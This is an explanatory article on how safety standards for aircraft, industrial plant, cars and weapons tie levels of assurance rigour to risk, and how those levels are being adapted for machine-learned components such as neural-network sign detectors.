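# Levels of rigour in safety assurance, and how much confidence each assurance activity adds to a learned system

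## Assurance, confidence and what changes when a component is learned

Safety assurance is the part of engineering that finds out whether a system is safe enough for its intended use and gives other people good reason to believe the answer. Engineers do this work when designing aircraft, cars, railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where a software fault can injure or kill. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) adopts the International Organization for Standardization's definition of assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". An assurance activity is any work that supplies these grounds, such as a test, a design review, a data audit or a mathematical proof.

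Engineers do more assurance work, and do it more thoroughly, where failure would do more harm. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, calls the extent of this work the "level of rigor". Whitford (2015) explains in *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment* that the term means the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for sufficient confidence in a piece of software.

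Most assurance methods were developed for software that people write line by line. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera, gets its behaviour from training on data. The older methods still partly apply to such a component, but there is no established measure of how much confidence each one adds.

### Verification, validation and the safety case

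Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, and validation checks that those requirements are the right ones for the system's purpose. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this as the difference between building the system correctly and building the right system. Suppose the requirements for the sign detector cover every permanent sign at an airport. Verification would establish whether the detector finds those signs. Validation might reveal that pilots also depend on temporary signs beside construction work. Because the requirements leave those signs out, a detector could pass all its verification tests and still be unsafe.

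Mathematical proof belongs with verification. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who notes that one can prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, but no mathematical argument can settle whether the specification does anything useful. Machine learning engineers use "validation" in another sense. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out that it means the frequent scoring of a model during training, which the development team uses to adjust the training process. A good score on a "validation set" therefore doesn't show that anyone independent has checked whether the system suits its users.

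A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with the results of these activities as evidence. Developers start with a top-level safety claim and break it down into narrower claims until each one is supported by evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a case whose top-level claim is that deploying an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two claims support it: that the model would not make conventional attackers more capable, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks.

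Bloomfield and Rushby, who have developed a stricter form of safety case called Assurance 2.0, want developers to state separately what they measured and what they infer from it. They give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning aircraft and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, even though the fuselage had more holes, because the count covered only aircraft that had survived, and planes with heavily damaged engines had not come back.

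### Failure probability, confidence and rigour

A safety claim often includes a failure probability, for example that a reactor's shutdown system fails less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. Confidence is the probability that this claim is true, given the evidence. Rigour describes how many assurance activities the developers carried out, how thorough those activities were and how independent the checkers were. People who discuss safety often confuse failure probability, confidence and rigour.

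Barrett and colleagues use a weather forecast to distinguish a claim from confidence in it. If a forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, such forecasts have been wrong 1 time in 20, and the record is a fair guide to the future, a listener can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable such forecasts have been, and it would be separate from the forecast even if the forecast were itself a probability. Similarly, a failure probability describes a system, while confidence describes what people know about the system. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) observe in *Confidence* that engineers often carry out analyses that raise confidence without changing the system.

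An assessor can gain confidence by making a weaker claim. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give the example of someone who is 90% confident that a subsystem reaches one level in a standard and who might, with some extra modelling, become 99% confident that it exceeds the level below.

Doubt about a claim also adds to users' risk. Bloomfield and colleagues model an assessor's belief as a distribution over possible failure probabilities, with 0.003 as the most likely value. The average is 0.004 when the distribution is narrow, but high values in the tail raise it to 0.01 when the distribution is so wide that the assessor is only 67% confident that the failure probability is below 0.01.

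They derive a worst case as well. Let an assessor have confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, and let nothing more be available. The most pessimistic reading is that the system fails with probability y if the claim is true, and always fails if the claim is false. The chance of failure on the next occasion is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

To support a target failure probability of 1 in 1,000 with a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence in the claim. At 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.05, or 1 failure in 20, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt about the claim. This bound rests on the severe assumption that the system is certain to fail if the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that milder assumptions are possible, though harder to defend. If the assessor could show that the failure probability is at worst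 1 in 100, the bound at 95% confidence would drop to about 6 in 10,000, which meets the target.

There is no comparable formula for deriving confidence from rigour. A very thorough test programme should lower confidence in the component if it finds dangerous failures. Safety standards nevertheless use levels to tie rigour to risk, and these levels have several meanings. According to Graydon's *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, they specify how much confidence a system and its parts need, and they also roughly indicate how much confidence the evidence justifies.

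In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say they think numerical estimates would help engineers decide how far to relax rigour for less critical items. They concede that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on calculated risk estimates that were far too low, while engineers were seriously worried about seals in cold weather. Words can mislead too, as when planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted "fair chance" in different ways.

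### How a result changes confidence

Bayes' rule connects confidence before a result to confidence after it. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A confidence of 0.75 corresponds to odds of 3, since 0.75 divided by 0.25 is 3. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

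odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an activity's result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The confidence gain is the change in confidence from adding that result to the existing evidence.

Suppose a claim about a component starts with a confidence of 0.5, or odds of 1. The component passes a certain test with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. If the component passes, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds rise from 1 to 3 and confidence rises by 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Counting gives the same answer. Among 200 such components, 100 satisfy the claim and 90 of those pass, while 30 of the other 100 also pass. Of the 120 that pass, 90, or 75%, satisfy the claim.

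Had the component failed, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and confidence would have dropped to 0.125. A pass has a probability of 0.6 and a failure 0.4, so the average confidence after the test is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.5, the same as before it. The expected change in confidence from any test is zero. If a developer is sure that an activity will raise confidence, either the starting figure was too low or the activity is not a real test.

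The gain also depends on where confidence stood before. For the same test:

| Confidence before | After a pass | Gain from a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.93 |

Confidence may thus be high after an activity that added little to it. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of this, and recommend looking at measures of how strongly evidence bears on a claim. One is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. This logarithm is the same in every row of the table. Philosophers have proposed many other measures, and two of them can rank the same evidence in opposite orders.

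Even an activity's likelihood ratio varies with the claim. For example, the claim might be that the sign detector misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 flights, and the test might be 1,000 flights without a miss. A detector that misses 1 sign in 10,000 flights has about a 90% chance of passing. One that misses 3 makes the claim false but still passes 74% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2. One that misses 30 passes 5% of the time, so the ratio is 18. The value of the test therefore depends on which kinds of bad detector the assessor considers plausible.

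Evidence can also add no confidence in a claim. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a test oracle, which decides whether each test passed, that engineers had validated on the previous version of a system. The requirements have since changed slightly. The old validation results are just as probable if the oracle is unsound for the new requirements as if it is sound, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the gain in confidence is zero.

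How much confidence an activity adds also depends on the evidence already collected. After a large set of successful tests, another success of the same kind is expected and adds little. For these reasons, a list that gave each assurance activity a single fixed score would be wrong for most of its uses.

Doctors can estimate the two probabilities in the ratio for a medical test by counting results among patients whose condition they know, but safety engineers rarely have a large collection of components that they know to be safe or unsafe. Graydon notes that even proponents of probabilistic methods admit that much of their input is expert opinion for software whose failure would be very serious.

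### What training changes

In a conventional project, engineers write requirements, turn them into a design and then into code, and trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. Nobody knows how to write a requirement such as "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixel values, so developers instead collect examples, often labelled with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its errors on them are small. Ashmore and colleagues say that the data encode the requirements. This specification is incomplete because no one can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs. Safety then depends on what the National Academies report calls a form of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs.

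Using labelled data as a specification makes verification harder to separate from validation. If the people who label the images overlook faded signs in both the training and test data, a detector that ignores faded signs will score well because it meets a specification that is wrong. Checking the data therefore serves some of the same purpose as reviewing written requirements for other components.

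Code review adds much less confidence for a learned component than for conventional software. The program that runs a neural network is mostly repeated arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers produced by training. A reviewer could understand every line and still not know whether the network detects signs in rain. A badly trained network is almost as likely to pass code review as a well trained one, so for claims about detection, the likelihood ratio of a clean review is close to 1. Code review is still useful for claims about the surrounding program, such as that it does not crash. The National Academies report concludes that code analysis and requirements tracing may not suffice for learned components, and that verification has to rely on testing because formal methods do not scale to large networks.

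Some error is normal in a learned component. Images can be ambiguous, labels can be wrong, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A network may also pick up a cue that happens to work in the training data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Engineers can sometimes argue that a small, thoroughly analysed conventional program contains no faults, and Bloomfield and colleagues allow for such a claim in their calculations. For a network that interprets camera images, engineers have to state an error rate and the conditions under which it holds. The rest of the system must then cope with the errors, for example by slowing a car down until its camera can identify an object ahead.

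The inputs a system receives in use may differ from those it was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. This can happen because the training data left out fog or snow, because the data came from a simulator, or because rare cases become common. The National Academies report gives the example of a medical imaging system that developers train on patients at a university hospital and then install in a hospital that treats veterans or rural patients. Shift weakens test evidence. If the test images contain no fog, a detector that fails in fog can pass as easily as one that does not, so passing is no evidence of how well it performs in fog. A system can monitor whether it has left its intended conditions, but if the monitor is also a learned component, it will make mistakes too.

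Much of the world also keeps producing things that no data set contains, such as new types of vehicle. Developers respond by collecting new examples and retraining, which produces a different component. Test results from before the retraining apply to the new component only as far as someone can show that the relevant behaviour has not changed.

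## How safety standards set levels of rigour for conventional software

Engineers who work to a standard with levels of rigour list a system's hazards, judge how bad each outcome would be, and use that judgement to give the software a level. The level determines which assurance activities they must carry out. The main standards for aircraft, industrial plant, cars and weapons follow this sequence, but they differ in what counts towards the level and in whether a level comes with a failure probability.

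### From hazard to objectives in aviation

For a system that pumps fuel between an aircraft's tanks, safety analysts ask what would happen if it stopped, worked wrongly, or started when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that loss of a function is often less serious than malfunction or unintended activation. A crew may cope with pumps that have stopped, but pumps that move fuel to the wrong tank could unbalance the aircraft or starve an engine.

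The analysts then put each of these failure conditions into one of five categories. A catastrophic condition would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, or overload the crew so badly that they couldn't be relied on. The other three categories, in decreasing order of severity, are major, minor and no effect. Designers use the results to change the aircraft, for instance by adding a backup system. Once the design is settled, software whose failure could lead to a catastrophic condition is assigned Level A, software whose failure could lead to a hazardous one Level B, and so on down to Level E.

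DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA completed in 2011, lists objectives for each level. Regulators accept it as one way to show that software meets airworthiness rules. A developer who chooses it should satisfy every objective for the assigned level, according to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. An objective is a result to establish, such as that the software's requirements comply with those of the system around it, and the developer chooses how to establish it.

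| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Catastrophic |
| B | 69 | 18 | Hazardous |
| C | 62 | 5 | Major |
| D | 26 | 2 | Minor |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

Independence means that the person who checks an item did not produce it. Published counts of the objectives that need independence differ. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, 3 more at each level than the table. The table's lower counts agree with the annex tables of DO-178C, where only two objectives need independence at Level D, both in quality assurance.

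The largest step is from Level D to Level C, which adds 36 objectives. At Level D, developers check the software's high-level requirements against the system's requirements and then test the finished program against the high-level requirements. Level C adds low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from, along with checks on the software's architecture and source code. Level B adds only seven objectives. Six are checks that the requirements, architecture and code are verifiable and suit the computer they will run on, and the seventh is a stricter measure of test coverage. Level A adds two more objectives, which are a still stricter coverage measure and checks on any machine code that developers can't trace to source code. It also raises the number of objectives that need independence from 18 at Level B to 30.

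The coverage measures show what "stricter" means here. Suppose a warning should sound if an aircraft is low and either its landing gear or its flaps are up. Level C requires statement coverage, meaning that the tests run every statement in the program. One test in which the warning sounds may be enough for this piece of code. Level B requires decision coverage, so there must also be a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage, usually shortened to MC/DC, in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

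| Low? | Gear up? | Flaps up? | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The first two rows differ only in height, the first and third only in the gear, and the last two only in the flaps. If a programmer had typed "and" in place of "or", the warning would sound only with both gear and flaps up. Two tests, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false, would satisfy decision coverage but miss this mistake. The first row above would catch it.

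Developers must derive these tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Rushby points out that MC/DC therefore also forces developers to write requirements nearly as detailed as the code's branches, because tests derived from vaguer requirements would miss some branches. The measurement also exposes code that no requirement leads to, which might do something unintended in flight.

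### Why aviation gives software no failure rate

Aviation regulators apply failure probabilities to failure conditions of the aircraft. As a guide, a catastrophic condition should occur less than once in 10^9 flight hours, a hazardous one less than once in 10^7 and a major one less than once in 10^5.

Rushby reports two ways to arrive at the figure of 10^-9 per hour for catastrophic conditions. The first assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, about 10^7 hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic conditions each, there are 100 conditions, and each has to be rarer than about one in 10^9 hours if none is to be expected during the fleet's life. The second starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to system failures. System failures therefore caused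 about 10^-7 serious accidents per hour, and dividing that rate among 100 conditions also gives 10^-9.

Designers can meet such a target with redundant parts whose failure rates they know. However, the analysis does not assign failure rates to software. Under DO-178C, developers show that the program meets its requirements, and a level does not imply a failure rate that analysts could include in their calculations.

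The reason is how software fails. Valves wear out at different times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate by observing many of them. But every copy of a program has the same design faults, and a fault can cause a failure whenever the inputs that trigger it occur. Aviation at first tested the reliability of software statistically, as it did for other components. Rushby writes that by the late 1970s software had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern, and the original DO-178 followed in 1982. A rate of 10^-9 per hour would in any case be hard to observe, since 10^9 hours is about 114,000 years.

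The higher levels are for functions that must fail less often, and they add more evidence of correctness. The standard does not explain how that evidence leads to fewer failures, which Rushby calls a conundrum.

### Industrial plant, cars and weapons

Other industries have made different choices about what determines a level and where the numbers apply.

| Scheme | Levels, from least to most demanding | What determines the level | Failure probabilities |
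|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C, aircraft | E to A | Severity | For aircraft failure conditions, not for software |
| IEC 61508, industrial systems | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | Risk reduction needed | For each level, covering the whole safety function |
| ISO 26262, road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | For random hardware failures only |
| MIL-STD-882E, US military | 5 to 1 | Severity and the software's degree of control | None for software |

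An "A" is the most demanding level for an aircraft but the least demanding of the four for a car.

IEC 61508 ties its safety integrity levels, or SILs, most closely to numbers. Suppose the pressure in a chemical reactor would rise dangerously once every 10 years, and the plant's operator can tolerate a rupture once in 5,000 years. An automatic shutdown may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed. SIL 2 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, so the shutdown needs SIL 2. Each further level is ten times stricter, and SIL 4 ends at 1 in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the standard uses dangerous failures per hour, from 10^-5 at the lenient end of SIL 1 to 10^-9 at the strict end of SIL 4.

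These numbers apply to the complete safety function, including sensors, computer and valves. Engineers calculate the contribution of random hardware failures from data on the parts. For design faults, including those in software, they use the development and checking techniques that the standard recommends for the SIL. A certificate for "SIL 3 software" therefore shows which process the developers followed, not that anyone has measured a failure probability below 1 in 1,000. Critics of integrity levels object that this reasoning is circular, because a system counts as SIL 3 if its developers used the process for SIL 3 systems. They also object to labels such as "SIL 3 heat exchanger", because a SIL belongs to a safety function and not to an individual part.

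ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazardous situation for severity from 1 to 3, for exposure (how often a vehicle is in such a situation) from 1 to 4, and for controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means that drivers can rarely prevent the harm. The resulting automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) corresponds to the sum of the three ratings, with 10 giving ASIL D, 9 giving C, 8 giving B and 7 giving A. Lower totals give QM, which means that ordinary quality management is enough. Losing the brakes on all four wheels is typically an ASIL D hazard, while losing only the rear brakes is typically ASIL C.

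The car standard also lets designers split a requirement between redundant parts. Two headlights that each meet ASIL A can together satisfy an ASIL B requirement if no single fault can disable both. If the same faulty program controls both lamps, they can fail together, so the second lamp adds little safety.

MIL-STD-882E, the military standard whose term "level of rigor" the previous section introduced, also asks how much control the software has. JS-SSA's *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the US armed services' software safety authorities, sets out the steps. Developers break the system down into functions, record the consequences if each one fails, and trace the safety-significant functions to the software that performs them. They then look up a criticality index for each software function in a matrix:

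| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant and fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the hazard is catastrophic, software that can release a weapon without anyone being able to intervene gets index 1, and software that only gives an operator information to weigh against other information gets index 3. Index 4 requires tests aimed at safety. Index 3 requires deeper tests and an analysis of requirements and architecture, index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. The guide lists more tasks for each level, which a programme may tailor if the buyer and the developer both approve.

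For software, the standard replaces the probability it uses for other risks with degree of control, because engineers can rarely estimate how likely a given software function is to fail. The substitution is sensible, but the resulting index reflects only how much damage faulty software could do before something else stops it, not how likely the software is to be faulty.

### Whether a higher level yields safer software

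All four schemes assume that software developed at a higher level is less likely to cause harm, but the documents offer little support for this. In *Explicate '78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C as an explicit safety argument, working from Level D up to Level A. For many objectives, they could not find a reason in the standard or its supporting material. Members of the committee that produced DO-178C had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed much less on the reasons, and less still on why an objective belonged to one level and not another.

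Lower levels also pose a logical problem, because if the argument for Level A needs all of its evidence, removing some of it should make the argument fail. Rushby considers several responses. Deleting a claim that the conclusion depends on makes the argument unsound. Accepting weaker evidence for a claim leaves the argument intact but weaker, and he advises weakening the evidence evenly, since an argument seems to be about as strong as its weakest part. Developers can also restructure the argument, as Level D does by dropping the low-level requirements and connecting the high-level requirements to the code in a single longer step. None of these responses shows how much confidence is lost at lower levels.

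The best-known comparison of levels comes from the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft. The UK Ministry of Defence was about to take delivery of it and had outside specialists examine the code because the aircraft contained so much safety-critical software (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The specialists used static analysis, which looks for faults in code without running it. Andy German of the defence company QinetiQ later summarised findings from military avionics in CrossTalk (2003), a US journal of defence software. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled systems such as engines, fuel and anti-skid brakes.

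German reported no discernible difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A and Level B code. The programming language seemed to matter far more. The worst C program had 500 anomalies per 1,000 lines, while programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada suited to mathematical proof, averaged 4. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. German concluded that even the most extensive testing leaves behind anomalies that static analysis can find.

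The finding is much weaker than it looks. Dewi Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams at the inspection company Lloyd's Register, disputed it on an engineers' mailing list. Daniels wrote in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that a tight schedule had forced the teams to analyse the code before its developers had tested it. MC/DC, one of the main differences between Levels A and B, can't have removed faults from programs that nobody had yet tested. Daniels added that some of the software may have been through the full DO-178B process, but most had not.

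The anomalies the teams recorded also ranged from defects that could contribute to a hazardous failure to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels analysed the worst C program and found that its code didn't match its design, which didn't match its requirements. The engineer who reviewed it for the regulator rejected it, and Lockheed, the aircraft's maker, eventually replaced it with another supplier's software. The program's anomaly rate therefore comes from software that failed to gain approval.

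Even with fully tested code, the comparison would have been a poor test of levels in general. The teams looked only at Levels A and B, because analysing all the aircraft's software would have cost too much. DO-178B, the edition then in force, had 66 objectives at Level A and 65 at Level B, so the two groups were supposed to receive similar treatment apart from independence and coverage. Comparing Level B with Level D, which had 28 objectives, would have been more informative. German also published anomaly rates by language rather than by level, and gave no count of the programs or lines at each level, so readers can't work out how large a difference the analysis could have detected. Jones (2019) remarked in the same discussion that the article summarises the data without including them.

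The comparison of languages has a similar weakness. Ellims (2019) asked whether the SPARK code was better because of SPARK or because better programmers wrote it. Daniels mentioned elsewhere that developers had specified the best program formally and verified it with proof tools, so its low rate may be due as much to those methods as to the language.

Daniels was recalling work from about two decades earlier, and German did not reply when Daniels tried to contact him. Still, Daniels's account is specific and comes from someone who did the analysis. Thomas (2019), who had cited the article as evidence that code can pass MC/DC testing and still contain many defects, responded that the article had "certainly misled" him. The C-130J results provide no evidence that levels make a difference and very little that they don't.

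Better data are scarce because companies that develop aircraft software don't publish their internal records. Rushby notes that outsiders therefore learn about faults mainly from incident reports. Dodd and Habli (2012), in *Safety certification of airborne software*, did obtain data from 9 aerospace projects with 58 software releases, and used them to predict the outcome of certification audits. These audits check whether developers have followed the standard, so predicting their results doesn't show whether software that passes fails less often in flight. Controlled experiments are also difficult, because it is hard to find participants who resemble a professional avionics team.

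Even if failure records were open, a simple count of failures by level would not isolate the effect of the extra objectives, because engineers don't assign levels at random. Level A software controls more dangerous functions, often has backups, and probably goes to more experienced teams. Its failures also attract more investigation than those of a Level D cabin system.

### The service record as a defence

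Defenders of DO-178C rely mainly on experience. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to software error, even though software had been taking over more of the work of flying for decades. Software had also made flight safer, notably through warning systems that largely ended accidents in which disoriented crews flew sound aircraft into the ground. Committees of engineers, companies and regulators revised the standard's objectives over several editions in response to what had gone wrong. On this view, a level reflects what experienced people have found sufficient, even where they can't agree on the reasons.

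This record is evidence that the whole system of aircraft certification works, but it is harder to say how much the objectives contributed. Rushby lists other possible causes: investigators examine every accident thoroughly, new aircraft resemble old ones, few companies build these systems and most have long experience, and aircraft makers supervise their suppliers closely. He worried that outsourcing was weakening some of these. The record also combines software of every level, so it can't show that Level A software is safer than the same software would have been at Level B.

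Incident reports suggest that the remaining risk lies in the requirements. Rushby finds that essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Programming errors may be absent from the reports because the extra code checks at Levels A and B removed them, so their absence doesn't show that those checks are wasted. The reports do show that extra checks of code against requirements can't make up for requirements that are wrong.

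Holloway and Graydon reach the same conclusion from the text of the standard. DO-178C establishes that software is correct, but correct software is safe only if a separate safety process has supplied adequate requirements. That process also assigns the software's level. If it assigns Level D to software that could cause a catastrophe, developers can satisfy every objective for that level and still be more likely to miss a critical error than at the correct level.

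Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a sensor. In its hazard assessment, Boeing had classed unintended activation of this function in normal flight as major, two categories below catastrophic. The software did what its requirements specified, and more thorough testing against them would have confirmed that.

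Researchers have proposed one way to connect levels with failure rates. Rushby, building on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, suggests treating a level as grounds for believing that software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of this, but an assessor might reasonably think perfection more probable for Level A software than for Level B. Perfect software never fails, so:

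probability of failure ≤ probability of imperfection × probability of failure if imperfect

Nuclear regulators in effect assume that a shutdown system's software is certain to be imperfect, and have developers test the system until they can claim that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If regulators accepted that the development process leaves at most a 1 in 10 chance of imperfection, tests supporting a failure rate of 1 in 100 demands would justify the same claim. Aviation regulators instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so confidence in the software has to come entirely from the development process.

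For DO-178B to support 10^-9 in this way, Level A software would need no more than a one in a billion chance of being imperfect, and Rushby doubts that it achieves this. Several serious incidents have involved software with far fewer than 10^9 hours of use, which suggests a failure rate of about 10^-7 per hour or worse. Aircraft also undergo extensive testing as complete systems, for which developers claim no credit under DO-178B. If that testing shows that imperfect software fails less than once in 1,000 occasions, the Level A process need only reduce the probability of imperfection to about 1 in 10,000 to reach 10^-7, since 10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7. Rushby offers this calculation as a plausible sketch. It does not distinguish failures per hour from failures per demand, and it gives no separate estimates for Levels B, C or D, so the size of the benefit from moving up a level remains unknown.

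## How levels of rigour and failure targets are being adapted to learned components

The most demanding levels for conventional software add checks on code, which reveal little about what a neural network has learned. Safety engineers have therefore drawn up new lists of tasks for learned components. Some also want to set numerical failure targets for these components, which DO-178C does not do for conventional software.

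### Which requirements lose their meaning

Meeting MC/DC, the coverage measure for Level A aircraft software, is weak evidence that a neural network works. The program that runs the network has so few decisions that a handful of images may exercise every branch, whether or not the network can recognise signs.

The US military's scheme has the same difficulty. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) concludes that developers probably couldn't complete the code analysis required at criticality index 1 for an AI function that could cause a catastrophe. Testing every possible input instead would take too long, even for small systems.

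Their main advice is to give such a function less control. If another safeguard can stop the hazard, the software counts as redundant and fault-tolerant, its index changes from 1 to 2, and the code analysis is no longer compulsory. This can make the whole system safer, but it adds no confidence in the function itself. Index 2 still requires an analysis of the detailed design. Nagy and Sivapragasam list questions from the Navy's ordnance safety office, including what such an analysis could mean when even the developers have a limited understanding of the network.

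*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. It offers replacements for many of the lost requirements, in the form of activities and the documents each one should produce. The table compares these with conventional requirements.

| Conventional requirement | Problem with a trained model | Replacement in AMLAS |
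|---|---|---|
| Detailed requirements for the code | Examples take their place | Requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
| Tracing code to requirements | No single number in the network corresponds to a requirement | Logs that justify choices about data and training |
| Coverage of the code | A few inputs may run all of it | Coverage of operating conditions |
| Correct output in every test | Some errors are normal | Limits on error rates, which must hold across stated conditions |
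| Independent checkers | Developers can train a model to pass tests they have seen | Independent checkers with test data hidden from the developers |

Coverage of operating conditions resembles code coverage but has a weaker basis, because engineers choose the conditions, whereas the program itself determines which conditions MC/DC tests must cover. For a system that recognises 43 types of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues divide time of day and weather into seven categories each, and the hidden part of the sign into eight. This gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and developers can list those for which they have no images. But if nobody thinks of stickers on signs, the list won't show that images of them are missing.

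For learned components, independence also applies to test data. Under AMLAS, one team collects final test data meant to make the model fail and withholds them from the team that trains it. Otherwise, developers could correct the model's answers to those particular examples without fixing the underlying weakness.

### Fourteen tasks for the US Navy

Bruce Nagy, a research engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center, proposed levels of rigour designed for AI. *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems* (Nagy, 2022) describes the two years of research behind them, which the Navy's ordnance safety office funded. (A CDRL lists the documents that a contractor must deliver.) The team invented a weapons-style development programme in which two robots deliver dangerous packages, and handing one to the wrong person would be a catastrophe. They drew up designs, wrote software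 and simulated training data with five classes and 17 attributes, then worked out which questions a careful developer should answer at each stage.

The accompanying slides by Nagy (2022) list fourteen tasks and assign them to five stages: requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding, and testing.

| Task | What developers do | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide whether the function counts as AI | Requirements |
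| 2 | Justify using AI instead of conventional code | Requirements |
| 3 | Justify how autonomous the function is | Requirements |
| 4 | Review good practice in AI development | Requirements, architecture, testing |
| 5 | Rank the attributes that matter for each class, as a baseline for judging the training data | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 6 | Group attributes by importance and by availability during a mission | Requirements, architecture, coding |
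| 7 | Review how the data were generated or collected | Requirements, architecture, coding |
| 8 | Set random test data aside before any developer uses them | Requirements, testing |
| 9 | Tabulate expected and actual results for missing and sparse data | Requirements, design, testing |
| 10 | Count which classes the model confuses | Design, testing |
| 11 | Measure the trade-off between detections and false alarms | Design, coding, testing |
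| 12 | Balance fit to the training data against performance on new data | Design |
| 13 | Analyse the subsystem's hazards | Design, coding, testing |
| 14 | Review good practice in algorithm development | Design, coding, testing |

Several of the early tasks might end with a decision not to use machine learning. In Task 1, a function counts as AI if developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the situations it will encounter. Task 2 is to decide whether a conventional program would do. If the training set would contain every input that could occur, Nagy recommends writing ordinary code.

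A component's level determines the stages at which developers carry out these tasks. Counting a task once for each stage gives the following totals:

| Level | Nagy's description | Stages with tasks | Different tasks | Total, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly confident | All five | 14 | 32 |
| 2 | Most confident | All except coding | 14 | 26 |
| 3 | Confident | Requirements, architecture, testing | 11 | 18 |
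| 4 | Somewhat confident | Requirements, testing | 11 | 14 |
| 5 | Minimally confident | Requirements | 4 | 4 |

Levels 1 and 2 contain the same fourteen tasks, except that at Level 1 developers repeat six of them during coding. Levels 3 and 4 share eleven tasks, and at Level 3 developers repeat four of them when they design the architecture. Repeating a check may reveal that something has changed since the requirements stage, but the same people, working from the same understanding of the mission, will often miss what they missed the first time.

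Nagy also gives no probability for "highly confident" or "most confident", and it isn't obvious from ordinary English that "highly" is the stronger of the two. The levels don't depend on the tasks' results either. For example, developers complete Task 10 by producing a table of the model's confusions, even if the table shows that the model regularly mistakes a bystander for the recipient.

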